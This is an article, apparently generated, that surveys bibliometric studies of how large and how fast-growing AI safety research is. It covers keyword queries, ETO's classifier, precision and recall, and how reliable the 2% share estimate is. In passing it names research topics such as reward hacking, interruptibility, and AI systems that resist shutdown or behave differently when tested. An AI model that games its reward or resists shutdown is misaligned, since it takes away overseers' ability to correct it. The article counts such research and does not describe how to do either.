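# Bibliometric and citation studies of the growth of AI safety research

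## What studies of AI safety publications measure

Bibliometrics measures research through its publications, citations and authorship records. Since about 2020, researchers have used it to study how fast AI safety is growing, how much of AI research it makes up, and whether AI safety researchers cite people outside the field and write papers with them. Their results differ widely, often because they count different papers as safety research.

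### The fields and where they publish

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, defines AI safety in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* as research "to identify, prevent, and mitigate unintended behavior in AI systems". People who accept this definition can still disagree about which research it covers. A broad definition includes robustness (whether a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or hostile), explainability and often bias, in any AI system, even a program that sorts X-rays. A frontier definition covers only misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk in highly capable systems, and interpretability research on those systems, which tries to establish what happens inside a model. A single institution can also change its scope. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) limited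 the second *International AI Safety Report* to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, whereas the 2025 edition had also covered bias, privacy and copyright.

AI ethics research studies the harms of AI to people and groups, such as discrimination, privacy loss and unaccountable decisions. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace it to critical theory, applied ethics and the social study of science, and trace AI safety to philosophers such as Nick Bostrom, who asked what would happen if machines became far more intelligent than people. "Mainstream machine learning" is defined by where work appears, chiefly the large general conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, so a paper can be both mainstream machine learning and safety research.

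Machine-learning researchers publish mainly at conferences, which review papers much as journals do in other fields. Ethics researchers have their own well-known conferences, including FAccT and AIES, but safety researchers have no equivalent. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project within CSET, notes that AI safety has no authoritative journal and no single category in the leading research repositories. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) searched ten conferences using a frontier definition of safety and found 97.1% of the safety papers at general machine-learning and language-processing conferences, along with about two-thirds of the ethics papers.

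Those percentages cover only conference papers. A good deal of safety work appears elsewhere, on arXiv (a server where authors post papers before peer review or without it), in company reports, and on the Alignment Forum (a curated site that opened in 2018). The mix also varies by topic. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies of safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. Of these studies, 40 were journal articles, 35 were arXiv preprints and 31 were conference papers.

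### From a set of papers to a percentage

All researchers who measure the field's size first choose a corpus (the set of papers to examine) and a rule for what counts as safety research. They then count the papers that satisfy the rule and compare that count with a total, usually the number of AI papers in the same corpus and period.

Silva collected 69,344 main-track papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 and removed 54 that had no usable abstract. A language model then used written definitions to put each paper into one of four classes: ethics; safety; reliability and explainability; or everything else. For each year, Silva divided the number of safety papers by the total number of papers the ten conferences had accepted.

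Each choice of which papers to count leaves some out. Silva excluded workshops by taking only main-track papers. Roytburg and Miller left out arXiv preprints because they are unreviewed, many reappear as conference papers, and no practical search would find all the relevant ones. These reasons are sensible, but the decision excludes a place where much safety work first appears. The denominator can also be uncertain. A conference's total is exact because it publishes a list of accepted papers, but no such list exists for the world's AI research. In July 2023, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham of CSET compared several ways of finding AI papers within one large corpus and concluded that the choice of method affects the findings.

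Studies of AI safety publications measure three quantities. The count is the number of safety papers. The growth rate is the increase in the count divided by its starting value, so a growth rate of 300% means the count has quadrupled. The safety share is the number of safety papers divided by the number of all AI papers in the same corpus and period.

Safety research increases its share of AI papers only if it grows faster than AI research as a whole. If researchers published 100 safety papers out of 5,000 AI papers in one year, and 400 out of 20,000 five years later, safety research would have grown by 300%, but its share would still be 2%. Silva reports shares for this reason. The ten conferences accepted 6,946 papers in 2020 and 20,160 in 2025, so a topic could nearly triple its output there without increasing its share.

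### Kinds of evidence

The oldest rule for selecting papers is a keyword search, which finds every paper whose title or abstract contains a word from a list. Roytburg and Miller compiled 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords by hand after reading surveys of both fields. Anyone can check and repeat such a search, but it can select unrelated papers because some keywords have several meanings. "Alignment", as Silva points out, may refer to human values or to lining up two images, and "bias" may be social or statistical.

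A trained classifier is a program that learns to recognise safety papers from examples that people have labelled as safety or not. ETO's staff labelled 2,806 articles for this purpose. Language-model reading avoids most of that labelling, because the researcher gives a general-purpose model a written definition along with each paper's title and abstract. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* applied this method to all 55,794 papers in its corpus. Roytburg and Miller combined two approaches by passing the papers that matched a keyword to a language model for a second decision.

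In text clustering, a computer groups texts by the similarity of their wording, and the researcher then examines and names the groups rather than defining topics in advance. This can reveal topics nobody thought to search for, although somebody still has to choose which texts to include.

Cit“and authorship records can be used to measure how AI safety research connects with other fields. A citation cluster is a group of papers that cite one another more than they cite papers outside the group. A co-authorship network links researchers who have written a paper together. Roytburg and Miller chose co-authorship because a joint paper is direct evidence of collaboration, while a citation is a noisy sign of influence. However, a co-authorship network shows no link between two groups who read each other's work closely but never write together. It also depends on how safety and ethics research are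 defined, since its links come only from papers that passed the safety or ethics filter.

### How well a rule finds safety papers

Precision is the share of selected papers that belong to the category. Recall is the share of papers in the category that the rule selected. The table below gives invented results for 1,000 papers, each sorted by both a careful reader and a program. The reader's labels are treated as correct.

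| | Reader: safety | Reader: not safety | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program selects | 80 | 40 | 120 |
| Program rejects | 20 | 860 | 880 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The program's precision is 80 out of 120, or 67%, and its recall is 80 out of 100, or 80%. Its total of 120 is only a fifth too high because the 20 papers it missed offset half of the 40 it wrongly included. A count can therefore be nearly right even when it includes many papers that don't belong.

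A search that finds more of the relevant papers (higher recall) usually also returns more irrelevant ones (lower precision). *An Ensemble Approach for Research Article Identification* (2023) tested ways of finding AI papers in general. The AI category in Web of Science, a commercial index of journals, had a recall of only 32.5%, so a count based on it would miss about two in three AI papers. One existing search method reached 66.9% recall with 98% precision. Combining methods raised recall to 97.3% but lowered precision to 91.5%.

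Nobody has correct labels for a million papers, so researchers estimate precision and recall by checking samples. *Quantifying the Benefit of Artificial Intelligence for Scientific Research* (2023) describes a hand check of 100 papers selected by a list of AI terms. Seventeen were not AI papers, which gives a precision of about 83%. A second check found 12 AI papers that the list had missed.

Cohen's kappa answers a different question: how far two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. In the table the reader and the program agree on 940 papers, or 94%. That sounds impressive until one notices that a program which rejected everything would agree with the reader 90% of the time. To correct for this, take how often each rater uses each label. By chance both would say "safety" for 0.12 × 0.10 = 1.2% of papers and "not safety" for 0.88 × 0.90 = 79.2%, a chance agreement of 80.4%. Then

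kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.94 − 0.804) ÷ (1 − 0.804) ≈ 0.69.

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level of chance. The program that rejected everything would score 0.

Silva had a second language model repeat the sorting. The two models agreed 98% of the time on whether to keep a paper as ethics or safety at all, with a kappa of 0.89. They agreed 85% of the time on whether that concern was central enough to the paper, but kappa fell to 0.46, conventionally called moderate. Most papers passed that test, so much of the agreement could have come about by chance. Gwet's AC1, a statistic less affected by lopsided labels, was 0.79. High agreement doesn't prove the labels are accurate, because both models can make the same mistake. Human labellers also disagree. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its corpus of scholarly articles,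 CSET researchers independently relabelled 256 of the articles and matched the first labels in 75% of cases.

### Why a rare category is hard to count

Because safety papers are a small minority of AI papers, even a modest rate of false positives can greatly inflate their measured share. Suppose 2 of 100 papers are about safety, and a program finds both but also wrongly selects 5% of the other 98 (4.9 papers). It then selects about seven papers, roughly five of which are not about safety. Its precision is 29%, and the measured share of safety papers is 6.9%, more than three times the true 2%.

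False positives also make growth look smaller. If the true share doubles from 2% to 4%, the same program selects 4 true papers and 4.8 false ones per 100, and the measured share rises from 6.9% to 8.8%, an increase of only about a quarter. A researcher who knew the false-positive rate exactly could subtract its effect, but a small error in that rate would change the result substantially. If the rate were 4% instead of 5%, a measured share of 6.9% would imply a true share of 3% instead of 2%.

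The program's precision is higher on a test sample rich in safety papers. If 50 of 100 test papers are about safety, the same program selects all 50 and only 2.5 others, for a precision of 95%. ETO took some of its labelled articles from safety-relevant conferences and workshops. This is a reasonable way to get enough training examples, but precision measured on such a sample may overstate the precision on a corpus where safety papers are rare.

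A common remedy is to sort papers twice. Silva told the first model to keep a paper when in doubt, which favours recall, and it kept 3,172 safety papers. A longer set of questions then removed 990 of these because safety was only a minor topic in them. The result is only as reliable as the second step, which had a kappa of 0.46 in this study.

### Who uses the figures

Funders and people who build up the field want to know where another grant or researcher would help most. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* presents its counts as a way to help set research priorities, and BlueDot, which makes grants in the field, funded the work. It found that most of the growth came from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations, and it recommends improving the quality and relevance of their work over adding more papers.

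Policy analysts use publications to look for gaps in safety research. Delaney and Guest (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, sorted 80 papers from three leading companies into nine approaches, and noted two others that academics and civil society were exploring but the companies had not published on. They acknowledge that companies may have good reasons not to publish some safety research, so an empty category does not prove neglect. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* compares companies by the share of their research that concerns safety, though its author doubts that this share tracks what matters. ETO's *Documentation* for its Research Almanac, a public dashboard of research statistics, warns against using publication data alone to decide which country is ahead.

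Critics count papers to show what a field leaves out. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that only 4% of corporate papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion, medicine and finance, and argues that companies neglect the risks of systems already in use. *Brainrot* (2026) uses topic counts to argue that researchers overlook deskilling and addiction. It puts safety at about 12% of papers at leading conferences in 2025, nearly twice Silva's figure for a similar group. Silva criticizes the neglect of racial harm, having found that none of 2,182 safety abstracts named Black communities. Silva accepts that part of the separation between safety and ethics comes from the definitions, which assign most work on social bias to ethics, and so also examines the vocabulary of each abstract, whatever its class.

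Historians of the field use publication counts to test common accounts of its history. *A genealogy of AI safety* compares yearly arXiv counts with 323 documented events from 2005 to June 2026, and reports that funding and research attention rarely change at the same time, as one tends to follow the other by years.

The best-known figure in the press is 2%, ETO's estimate of the share of the world's AI research that concerns safety, broadly defined. In April 2024, the news site Semafor reported it as a sign that there was more talk about safety than hard data. Later in the same article, the reporter wrote that the count behind the percentage, 30,000 safety papers in five years, "sounds significant" for such a new technology.

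## Counts from keyword searches and hand-built bibliographies

Before language models made it easy to sort a whole corpus, researchers could count safety papers by searching a database for characteristic words or by reading the literature and keeping a list. A hand-built list has fewer irrelevant entries than search results, but it includes only the papers its makers found.

### Thirteen queries in three databases

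In *AI safety* (2020), Juric, Sandic and Brcic of the University of Zagreb used keyword searches to find papers in Web of Science, Scopus (a similar commercial index) and Google Scholar, which is less selective and also covers preprints. They thought the field had plenty of surveys but no quantitative account. The papers they found date from 1985 to 2019, and they retrieved the data on 26 January 2020. They defined AI safety broadly, including AI ethics and AI policy as well as technical work on specifying what a system should do, making it robust, and monitoring and controlling it while it runs.

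A search for "AI safety" alone would have missed most of that, so they wrote thirteen queries for the different subfields. They adjusted the queries by hand in Scopus, checking samples until about 90% of the results were relevant, and then ran the same queries in the other two databases. They dropped some subfields, such as verifiability, because every query returned too many irrelevant results.

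They found strong growth starting in 2015. Explainability and interpretability together contributed more of it than any other subfield. AI ethics and research on adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to make a model fail) also grew strongly, as did value alignment, from a much smaller base. Fairness and privacy grew only slightly, and policy hardly existed as a topic before 2018. There was still very little work on reward hacking, in which a system scores well by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success, or on interruptibility, which concerns whether people can stop or correct a system that has an incentive to resist.

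The study's tables of journals and keywords indicate what kinds of papers its queries found. The journals with the most technical safety papers were *Expert Systems with Applications* (249), *IEEE Access* (237), *Neurocomputing* (200), *Information Sciences* (199) and *Applied Soft Computing* (154). These journals publish applied machine learning of every kind, and none specialises in safety. Machine learning is the most common keyword (3,052), as one would expect, but forecasting is fourth (1,289), and decision trees (1,017), fuzzy systems (929) and genetic algorithms (738) are also common.

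Fuzzy systems reason with rules whose terms hold to a degree, such as "if the temperature is fairly high", and researchers have advertised them as interpretable for decades. Juric and colleagues suggest that such methods were emerging as a complement to deep learning, but the search itself is a simpler explanation for their appearance in the results. The interpretability query matched any paper with "interpretable" or "interpretability" together with "artificial intelligence" anywhere in its record, which in a Scopus search of all fields includes the reference list. A paper on forecasting electricity demand with interpretable fuzzy rules would match if it cited an article in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

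The 90% figure may still be right. A paper on interpretable fuzzy rules is relevant to a query about interpretability even if it has nothing to do with safety, so it could easily pass a sample check. The figure also measures only precision, and the study doesn't report sample sizes or separate results for each query. If the researchers had checked 50 papers and found 45 relevant, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%.

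Some of the small subfields have the opposite problem. To count as interruptibility research, a paper had to contain "AI", "risk" and either "interruptibility" or "corrigibility". A value-alignment paper had to contain "artificial", "ethics" and either "value alignment" or "alignment problem", which leaves out many technical papers on learning what people want. The query for adversarial robustness was just the phrase "adversarial examples". So part of the gap in size between the subfields comes from some queries being more restrictive than others. The low count for reward hacking is easier to believe, because its query required only "AI" and any one of four names for the problem.

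The ethics count includes papers on existential risk because its query contained the terms "existential risk" and "superintelligence". Anyone who prefers a frontier definition would have to remove those papers, which isn't possible from the published counts.

The trend within a single subfield is the study's most dependable result, as long as irrelevant papers made up about the same proportion of the search results every year. But a trend in counts can't show whether safety's share of AI papers increased. Juric and colleagues list other limitations, including errors from the queries, the growing number of places to publish, and safety work that appears only on blogs or that organisations choose not to publish.

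### Why safety words select other papers

Roytburg and Miller tested their keyword lists on 225 papers, of which 75 were about safety, 75 about ethics and 75 about neither. The safety list matched 90.7% of the safety papers, but also 41.3% of the others. The ethics list did worse, matching 80% of the ethics papers and 56% of the others. If 2 in every 100 papers in a corpus were about safety, a search with the safety list's error rates would select about 42 of every 100, and at most two of those would be about safety.

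Part of the explanation is that the safety list includes "testing", "validation" and "honesty" as single words, alongside phrases such as "reward hacking" and "scalable oversight" that hardly occur outside safety research. Machine-learning researchers routinely report results on a validation set, which is data they hold back from training to tune a model, so the word "validation" does not show that a paper is about safety.

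"Robustness" is almost as common, because authors in every branch of the field write that their method is robust to noise, camera angle or the choice of settings. Roytburg and Miller listed "AI robustness" and "AI alignment research" instead of the single words "robustness" and "alignment", the latter of which is ambiguous. This choice excludes papers on aligning images, but also misses any alignment paper whose authors describe the topic in other words.

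*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* began with a broad keyword search. Any one of 23 terms was enough to label a paper "AI safety & reliability", and the terms included "control", "evaluation", "risk", "testing" and plain "alignment". The corpus consisted of research on language models and generative AI, where most papers evaluate something, so a term like "evaluation" could match papers that weren't about safety. A second stage followed, so the final classification didn't depend on these terms alone.

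Changes in vocabulary can also distort measured growth. Roytburg and Miller's list of safety terms includes "jailbreaking" and "prompt injection", which hardly anyone used for language models before the 2020s. A list compiled in 2025 fits the papers of 2025 best and misses more of the older ones, which makes the field seem to have grown faster than it did. The earlier Zagreb queries may have a similar problem. Several of them required the term "AI" or "artificial intelligence", and as that label became fashionable, more papers of the same kind would have matched.

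Both test results need some correction. Roytburg and Miller drew the 150 safety and ethics papers from the same surveys they had searched for keywords, so 90.7% is probably higher than the list would achieve on safety papers from elsewhere. The 41.3% false-positive rate can't apply to ordinary conference papers. At that rate, the safety list alone would have selected more than 6,000 of the 15,407 NeurIPS papers, but the safety and ethics lists together selected 1,970. The test may have counted the 75 ethics papers, which share much of their vocabulary with safety papers, as errors whenever they matched a safety term. The search of the full corpus may also have been stricter than the one in the test.

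The language model that made the second decision kept very different proportions of the matches from one venue to another:

| Venue, 2020–2025 | Papers | Matched a keyword | Kept by the model | Share of matches kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICLR | 10,599 | 613 | 602 | 98% |
| ICML | 7,979 | 449 | 406 | 90% |
| AAAI | 14,137 | 1,022 | 779 | 76% |
| NeurIPS | 15,407 | 1,970 | 1,038 | 53% |
| Language-processing conferences | 52,604 | 6,174 | 2,156 | 35% |
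| FAccT | 890 | 843 | 814 | 97% |
| AIES | 583 | 560 | 535 | 96% |

The low figure for language-processing conferences makes sense because hate speech and misinformation are ethics keywords but also standard topics in text classification. The difference between ICLR and NeurIPS is harder to explain, since they publish very similar work. The keywords matched 6% of papers at one and 13% at the other, and almost every match at ICLR was kept. The search seems to have run differently for the two conferences, which would affect any comparison between them.

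Two people checked the language model by labelling 120 papers by hand, and their labels closely matched its decisions. But all 120 papers had already matched a keyword, so the check couldn't reveal safety papers that the first search had missed, and no later filter can recover them.

### When growth began, and how fast it has been

Later keyword studies show that the field is growing but differ on when the growth started. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, reports increasing growth since 2016 and attributes it partly to the spread of deep learning. For *Global trends and governance insights in AI safety* (2025), Azmi, Abdul Rahim and Hassan searched Scopus for publications from 1995 to June 2025. They date the rapid growth from 2020 and report that 81.58% of the publications came from the last five years.

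These dates may reflect when each study ended more than any change in the field. If output grows by a constant 40% a year, about 81% of all papers published up to any given year are less than five years old. On a chart with a linear scale, such growth seems to take off shortly before the last year shown. Juric and colleagues stopped at 2019 and saw a turning point in 2015, while Azmi and colleagues stopped in 2025 and saw one in 2020. A chart of growth rates, or one with a logarithmic scale, would show whether the growth rate rose in either year.

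The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, has a more consistent series. Its staff searched the accepted papers of six conferences (AAAI, AIES, FAccT, ICML, ICLR and NeurIPS) for keywords related to "responsible AI", which covers privacy, fairness, transparency, and security and safety. The count rose from 329 papers in 2019 to 1,278 in 2024 and 1,521 in 2025, average growth of about 29% a year.

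Security and safety is now the largest of the four topics, having grown from 276 papers in 2023 to 521 in 2024 and 641 in 2025. Transparency and explainability, the subfield that Juric and colleagues had identified as the main source of growth, was still the largest in 2023, with 393 papers. It had 405 in 2025 but ranked third, behind fairness and bias. A paper can count under several topics, so the topic figures for 2025 add up to 1,756, although there were only 1,521 distinct papers.

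The number of responsible AI papers grew 3.1-fold between 2020 and 2025, but the total number of papers at the ten conferences in Silva's study grew almost as much, 2.9-fold. Responsible AI made up about 8% of the papers at each of the four general conferences in 2025, and Stanford HAI describes that share as flat since 2019. That description fits the series as a whole better than it fits each conference, since the share at AAAI fell from around 13% to 8% in a single year.

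FAccT and AIES provide a rough test of how much the AI Index search misses, because nearly everything they publish is about responsible AI. The search matched only 67% of FAccT papers and 55% of AIES papers in 2025. In Roytburg and Miller's data, the language model classified over 90% of the papers at both conferences as mainly about ethics or safety. If 2025 was a typical year, the AI Index search found about three-quarters of the relevant papers at FAccT and three-fifths at AIES. It may find a larger or smaller fraction at the general conferences, where it must also select some irrelevant papers, so the true share there could be above or below 8%.

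### Lists that people compiled by hand

Riedel and Deibel (2020) judged papers one at a time for their *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Riedel and Deibel wanted to help donors compare safety organisations and to give later projects a bibliography to build on.

Their main rule was that a paper had to be directly motivated by the challenge of making TAI turn out well, and had to contribute something substantial to it. They left out papers that somebody would probably have written without any concern about TAI. This was meant to exclude the many papers on adversarial examples that are relevant to safety but have other origins, without penalising authors who avoid mentioning TAI for the sake of appearances. They generally left out work on self-driving cars but included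 work on the foundations of decision theory. They set a low bar for quality and didn't require peer review, but a blog post needed some standing in the community.

The core of the database is about 360 items from 2016 to 2020, all in traditional research formats and from 17 organisations with a safety focus. Riedel and Deibel asked the organisations for lists of their work, and nearly all replied. The database also includes about 570 items from earlier years, blog posts and other institutions, but they didn't try to cover these completely. The largest producers of technical work were DeepMind, OpenAI, the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. When several organisations had supported a paper, Riedel and Deibel split the credit equally among them.

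Technical papers from the 17 organisations fell by almost a third, from 73 in 2019 to 50 in 2020. With papers from all other institutions included, the count fell only from 92 to 82, and with blog posts included it rose from 125 to 161. Riedel and Deibel could not explain the fall and warned readers against drawing strong conclusions from any of their data. They considered the pandemic, a move towards blogging, and delays in hearing about new papers as possible causes, though papers on governance and strategy showed no such decline. They also published on 22 December 2020, before the year ended. The AI Index count, which used a much broader category, rose by almost half between the same two years.

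In the comments on the announcement, a machine-learning researcher objected that the list favoured large organisations. The list included a paper by Dan Hendrycks with DeepMind co-authors, but not another of his from the same year with four times as many citations, which would have led the 2019 ranking. The researcher thought this hurt junior PhD students most. Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, including small ones, and that asking them was the most efficient way to find papers. Riedel added the missing work but expected to remove it at the next review, along with most of DeepMind's papers on the same subject.

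The two then argued about verification, which means proving that a neural network behaves correctly across a range of inputs. The critic thought that if a few people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a safety organisation, had done this work and nobody in academia had taken it up, their papers would have qualified, whereas papers that started a thriving academic subfield did not. Riedel conceded that this could happen, since MIRI would spell out the connection to TAI, and preferred to leave out both sets of papers.

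Under this rule, a safety problem can drop out of the count once mainstream researchers adopt it, because from then on they would write the papers anyway. Such a database can track the output of a community of committed researchers fairly well, but it is a much weaker measure of how far their concerns have spread. In the count that BlueDot funded, most of the field's growth was outside the dedicated safety organisations, where Riedel and Deibel had the least coverage.

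Even so, the database has been useful to others. The website *AI Safety Papers* lets people search it, and other researchers later extended it into a much larger collection of alignment texts.

The pseudonymous author Larks wrote annual reviews with a similar purpose, starting in 2016. In each, Larks went through the year's research by organisation and compared it with budgets and reserves to help donors decide where to give. The 2021 edition labels papers with 21 tags that Larks admits were not chosen scientifically, and it does not attempt a complete count. It fully covers a small organisation with one report, but includes only the papers that most interested Larks from a productive university group. Larks also regards concerns about algorithmic bias as essentially political and is sceptical of most work on near-term harms, so a reviewer with other views would have chosen different papers.

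Someone compiling a bibliography by hand can recognise relevant papers that a keyword search would miss. Larks praised a 2021 paper on imitation learning whose authors had explained on the Alignment Forum that it was about mesa-optimisers, trained systems that have developed their own goals. The string "mesa" appears nowhere in the paper, and Larks suspected that the authors had left it out because of the reviewers.

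## A classifier applied to the world's AI papers

Riedel, Deibel and Larks could judge papers one at a time because they had only hundreds to read. AI researchers publish hundreds of thousands of articles a year, so ETO trained the classifier that produced its 2% estimate to count the safety articles among them.

### From a definition to a trained classifier

ETO counts articles in its Merged Academic Corpus, which holds records of over 280 million scholarly works on every subject. The corpus combines five sources, including arXiv and the large open index OpenAlex. The same paper often appears in several sources, so ETO's software merges records that match on fields such as title and authors' surnames, and keeps the earliest year. A preprint and its later conference version should therefore count once, in the preprint's year.

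An article has to pass two models to count as safety research. The first classifies whether the article is about AI. It was trained on data from arXiv, where authors tag their papers by subject and editors correct the tags, and ETO runs it on everything published since 2010 with an English title or abstract. ETO then runs the safety classifier only on the articles that passed. If the first model misclassifies an article on AI governance as ordinary political science, the article never reaches the safety classifier.

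No comparable tags existed for safety, so CSET's analysts wrote a broad definition and revised it several times while testing it on real articles. ETO staff then labelled the 2,806 titles and abstracts.

ETO used weak supervision to get more training data without reading more articles. *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2019) describes the software for this method. A user writes rough rules, each of which labels some of the articles and may often be wrong. The software estimates each rule's reliability, largely from how often the rules agree with one another, and combines their results into a probable label for each article.

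ETO wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 matched words, patterns or ranges of years in an article's title, abstract, venue or date, and the other 14 checked whether the article belonged to a group with similar wording. For example, a matching rule might vote "safety" whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". ETO kept only rules with a precision of at least 74% on a development set, a portion of the data reserved for writing and testing the rules. Articles in that set received about five votes each on average, and the votes conflicted for roughly one article in ten.

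ETO added 15,000 unlabelled AI articles to the 2,806 labelled ones and put 70% of the total into a training set. It labelled that set using the rules and trained a logistic regression on the results. This simple model gives each feature of an article a weight and combines the weights into a probability. If articles about adversarial examples also tend to contain certain other words, the model can use those words to identify an article that the rules would miss because it lacks the phrase itself. ETO then ran the model over all the English-language AI articles in the corpus.

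### How often the classifier is right

The classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8% on the labelled articles that ETO held back for validation. At those rates, it would select about 109 articles for every 100 that are actually about AI safety. *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* (Aiken, Dunham and colleagues, 2024) reports similar accuracy for CSET's cybersecurity classifier, with 80% precision and 75% recall. It reports better results for identifying research about developing large language models, where a language model given written instructions achieved 88% precision and 100% recall.

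But the validation articles were not representative of the corpus. ETO also published an average score across the two classes, safety and not safety, which implies that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety and that the classifier wrongly selected about 13% of the others. If it made mistakes at that rate everywhere, it would select at least 13% of all AI articles. It selects only 2% or 3%, so it must be much better at rejecting ordinary AI articles. This is plausible because ETO chose many of the labelled articles for their possible connection with safety, which would make the ones that weren't about safety harder to reject than most AI articles.

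The classifier's precision on the whole corpus is therefore unknown. In ETO's first edition of results, it found about 30,000 safety articles among 1.2 million on AI. A false-positive rate of 1% would account for about 12,000 of them. If recall really is 80% and precision is between 50% and 100%, the true number is between 19,000 and 38,000, or 1.6% to 3.1% of AI articles.

A better classifier might not narrow the range much. The published scores imply that the classifier agreed with ETO's labels on about 85% of the validation articles, while CSET researchers agreed with ETO's labels on only 75% of a sample they relabelled. The sample may have contained harder cases, but human disagreement about how to apply the definition seems to have caused at least as much uncertainty as the classifier's errors.

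The use of publication years is a more specific concern for measuring growth. If a rule votes "not safety" for older articles, or "safety" for recent ones, it builds some growth into the labels. The classifier could pick this up without seeing any dates, by learning words that were common in recent years. ETO does not report how many rules used years or how much they affected the result. Retraining the classifier without those rules would show their effect.

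### Results by edition

ETO publishes the results in its Research Almanac, which covers six years at a time. Each update adds a new year and drops the oldest.

ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* (April 2024) reports about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, with 315% growth in annual output between 2017 and 2022. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* (April 2025) reports about 45,000 articles from 2018 to 2023, with growth of 312%. Both put safety at about 2% of AI research.

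The current edition of ETO's *Research Almanac*, dated August 2026, covers 2019 to 2024. In its country table, ETO lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author as 21% of all safety articles, which implies a total of about 56,000. China's 6,772 articles, listed as 12%, imply almost the same total. The equivalent table for ETO's count of all AI articles implies between 1.8 and 1.9 million, so safety's share would be about 3%.

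| Years covered | Safety articles | Growth, first to last year | All AI articles | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | about 30,000 | 315% | about 1.2 million | about 2% |
| 2018–2023 | about 45,000 | 312% | – | about 2% |
| 2019–2024 | about 56,000 (arithmetic) | – | about 1.85 million (arithmetic) | about 3% (arithmetic) |

ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models for 2019 to 2024, more than twice the estimate for AI safety.

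### Fast growth and a flat share

ETO attributes the unchanged 2% to the growth of AI research as a whole, but that can't be the whole explanation, because safety research grew much faster. According to ETO's *The state of global AI research*, the number of AI articles rose by 121% between 2017 and 2022, while the number of safety articles rose by 315%. AI output therefore grew to 2.21 times its 2017 level and safety output to 4.15 times, so safety's share in a single year must have grown by a factor of 4.15 ÷ 2.21, or nearly 1.9.

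DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) reports about 1,800 AI safety articles in 2017 and over 7,000 in 2022. If AI research as a whole grew at a steady rate, it produced about 130,000 articles in 2017 and 287,000 in 2022, so safety's share rose from about 1.4% to about 2.6%.

ETO's 2% is an average over six years, so it doesn't show a rise within that period. It also changes slowly between editions, because consecutive editions share five of their six years. Rounding makes changes even harder to see, since anything from 1.5% to just under 2.5% becomes 2%. The first edition was already at the upper edge of that range, as 30,000 out of 1.2 million is 2.5%.

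The 2% in the second edition is harder to explain. For 45,000 articles to round to 2%, the corpus would have needed about 1.8 million AI articles from 2018 to 2023. That is 50% more than the first edition's total, for a period that had moved by only one year. Perhaps ETO had added many AI articles to its corpus, or perhaps "about 2%" loosely described a figure closer to 3%. Either way, the claim that safety's share has stayed flat is much less well supported than the claim that it is small. ETO's growth rates suggest that the share was rising, at least until 2022.

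### Why the editions don't form a series

Some of the differences between the three totals come from changes in ETO's data, so the totals don't show a simple trend. If only the years covered had changed between the first two editions, the extra 15,000 articles would equal the output of 2023 minus that of 2017. Researchers would then have published about 17,000 safety articles in 2023, more than twice as many as in 2022. ETO did report an especially large jump in 2023. But it also keeps adding articles from earlier years as its sources supply them, and warns that the latest two years may be substantially incomplete, so the extra 15,000 may include older articles that were missing from the first edition.

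The American figures show a clearer break between editions. In the second edition, 30% of the 45,000 articles, or about 13,500, had an American author. The current edition has 11,829 such articles. If the data had not changed, the number should have risen, because the current edition covers 2024 instead of 2018 and American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024.

ETO's *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*, from October 2025, explains much of this. ETO had rebuilt its records of where authors work, adding more than 3.5 million country affiliations and correcting others, and it warned that some counts would fall as a result. It had also dropped the Web of Science data, which removed about 7% of the corpus's publications. ETO checked that the loss was fairly even across regions and fields and found no notable effect on aggregate figures. This check gives more support for comparing shares than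 for measuring a total's growth from one edition to the next.

The AI model has changed too. CSET first developed it in 2019, and Aiken and colleagues mention an updated version in December 2024. Only articles that the model identifies as AI research can count as safety research, so a new version can change both the number of safety articles and the total ETO compares them to.

The safety classifier, by contrast, may be out of date. ETO's *Introducing Research Almanac* describes it as new in May 2023, and ETO's log of major changes lists no retraining since, so its training data can have included very few articles about jailbreaking chatbots or about language models that behave differently when they detect that they are being tested. Aiken and colleagues point out that keyword searches can become outdated, and so can a classifier whose training labels came mostly from keywords. It might miss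 new topics, or select more irrelevant articles as words such as "alignment" become common in ordinary work on language models. Labelling a few hundred random articles from each year would show whether its accuracy has changed.

A careful comparison over time would apply the same version of both models to one version of the corpus and report each year separately. Growth rates within each edition are closer to this than comparisons of totals across editions, but they depend heavily on the first and last years.

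### What the estimate can support

The estimate is good evidence that safety research, even broadly defined, makes up a few percent of the world's AI articles. The true share could be as low as 0.3% only if most of the articles the classifier selects were not safety research, or as high as 20% only if it missed most of the articles that are. Counts limited to a few conferences cannot support conclusions about AI research worldwide.

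The classifier can't show how much research concerns catastrophic risk, because it gives each article a single yes-or-no label. An article about gender bias in word associations counts the same as one about AI systems that resist being shut down. For its first edition, ETO looked for prominent and fast-growing groups of safety articles. The themes it highlighted included data poisoning, algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning and gender bias, none of which is specific to highly capable systems.

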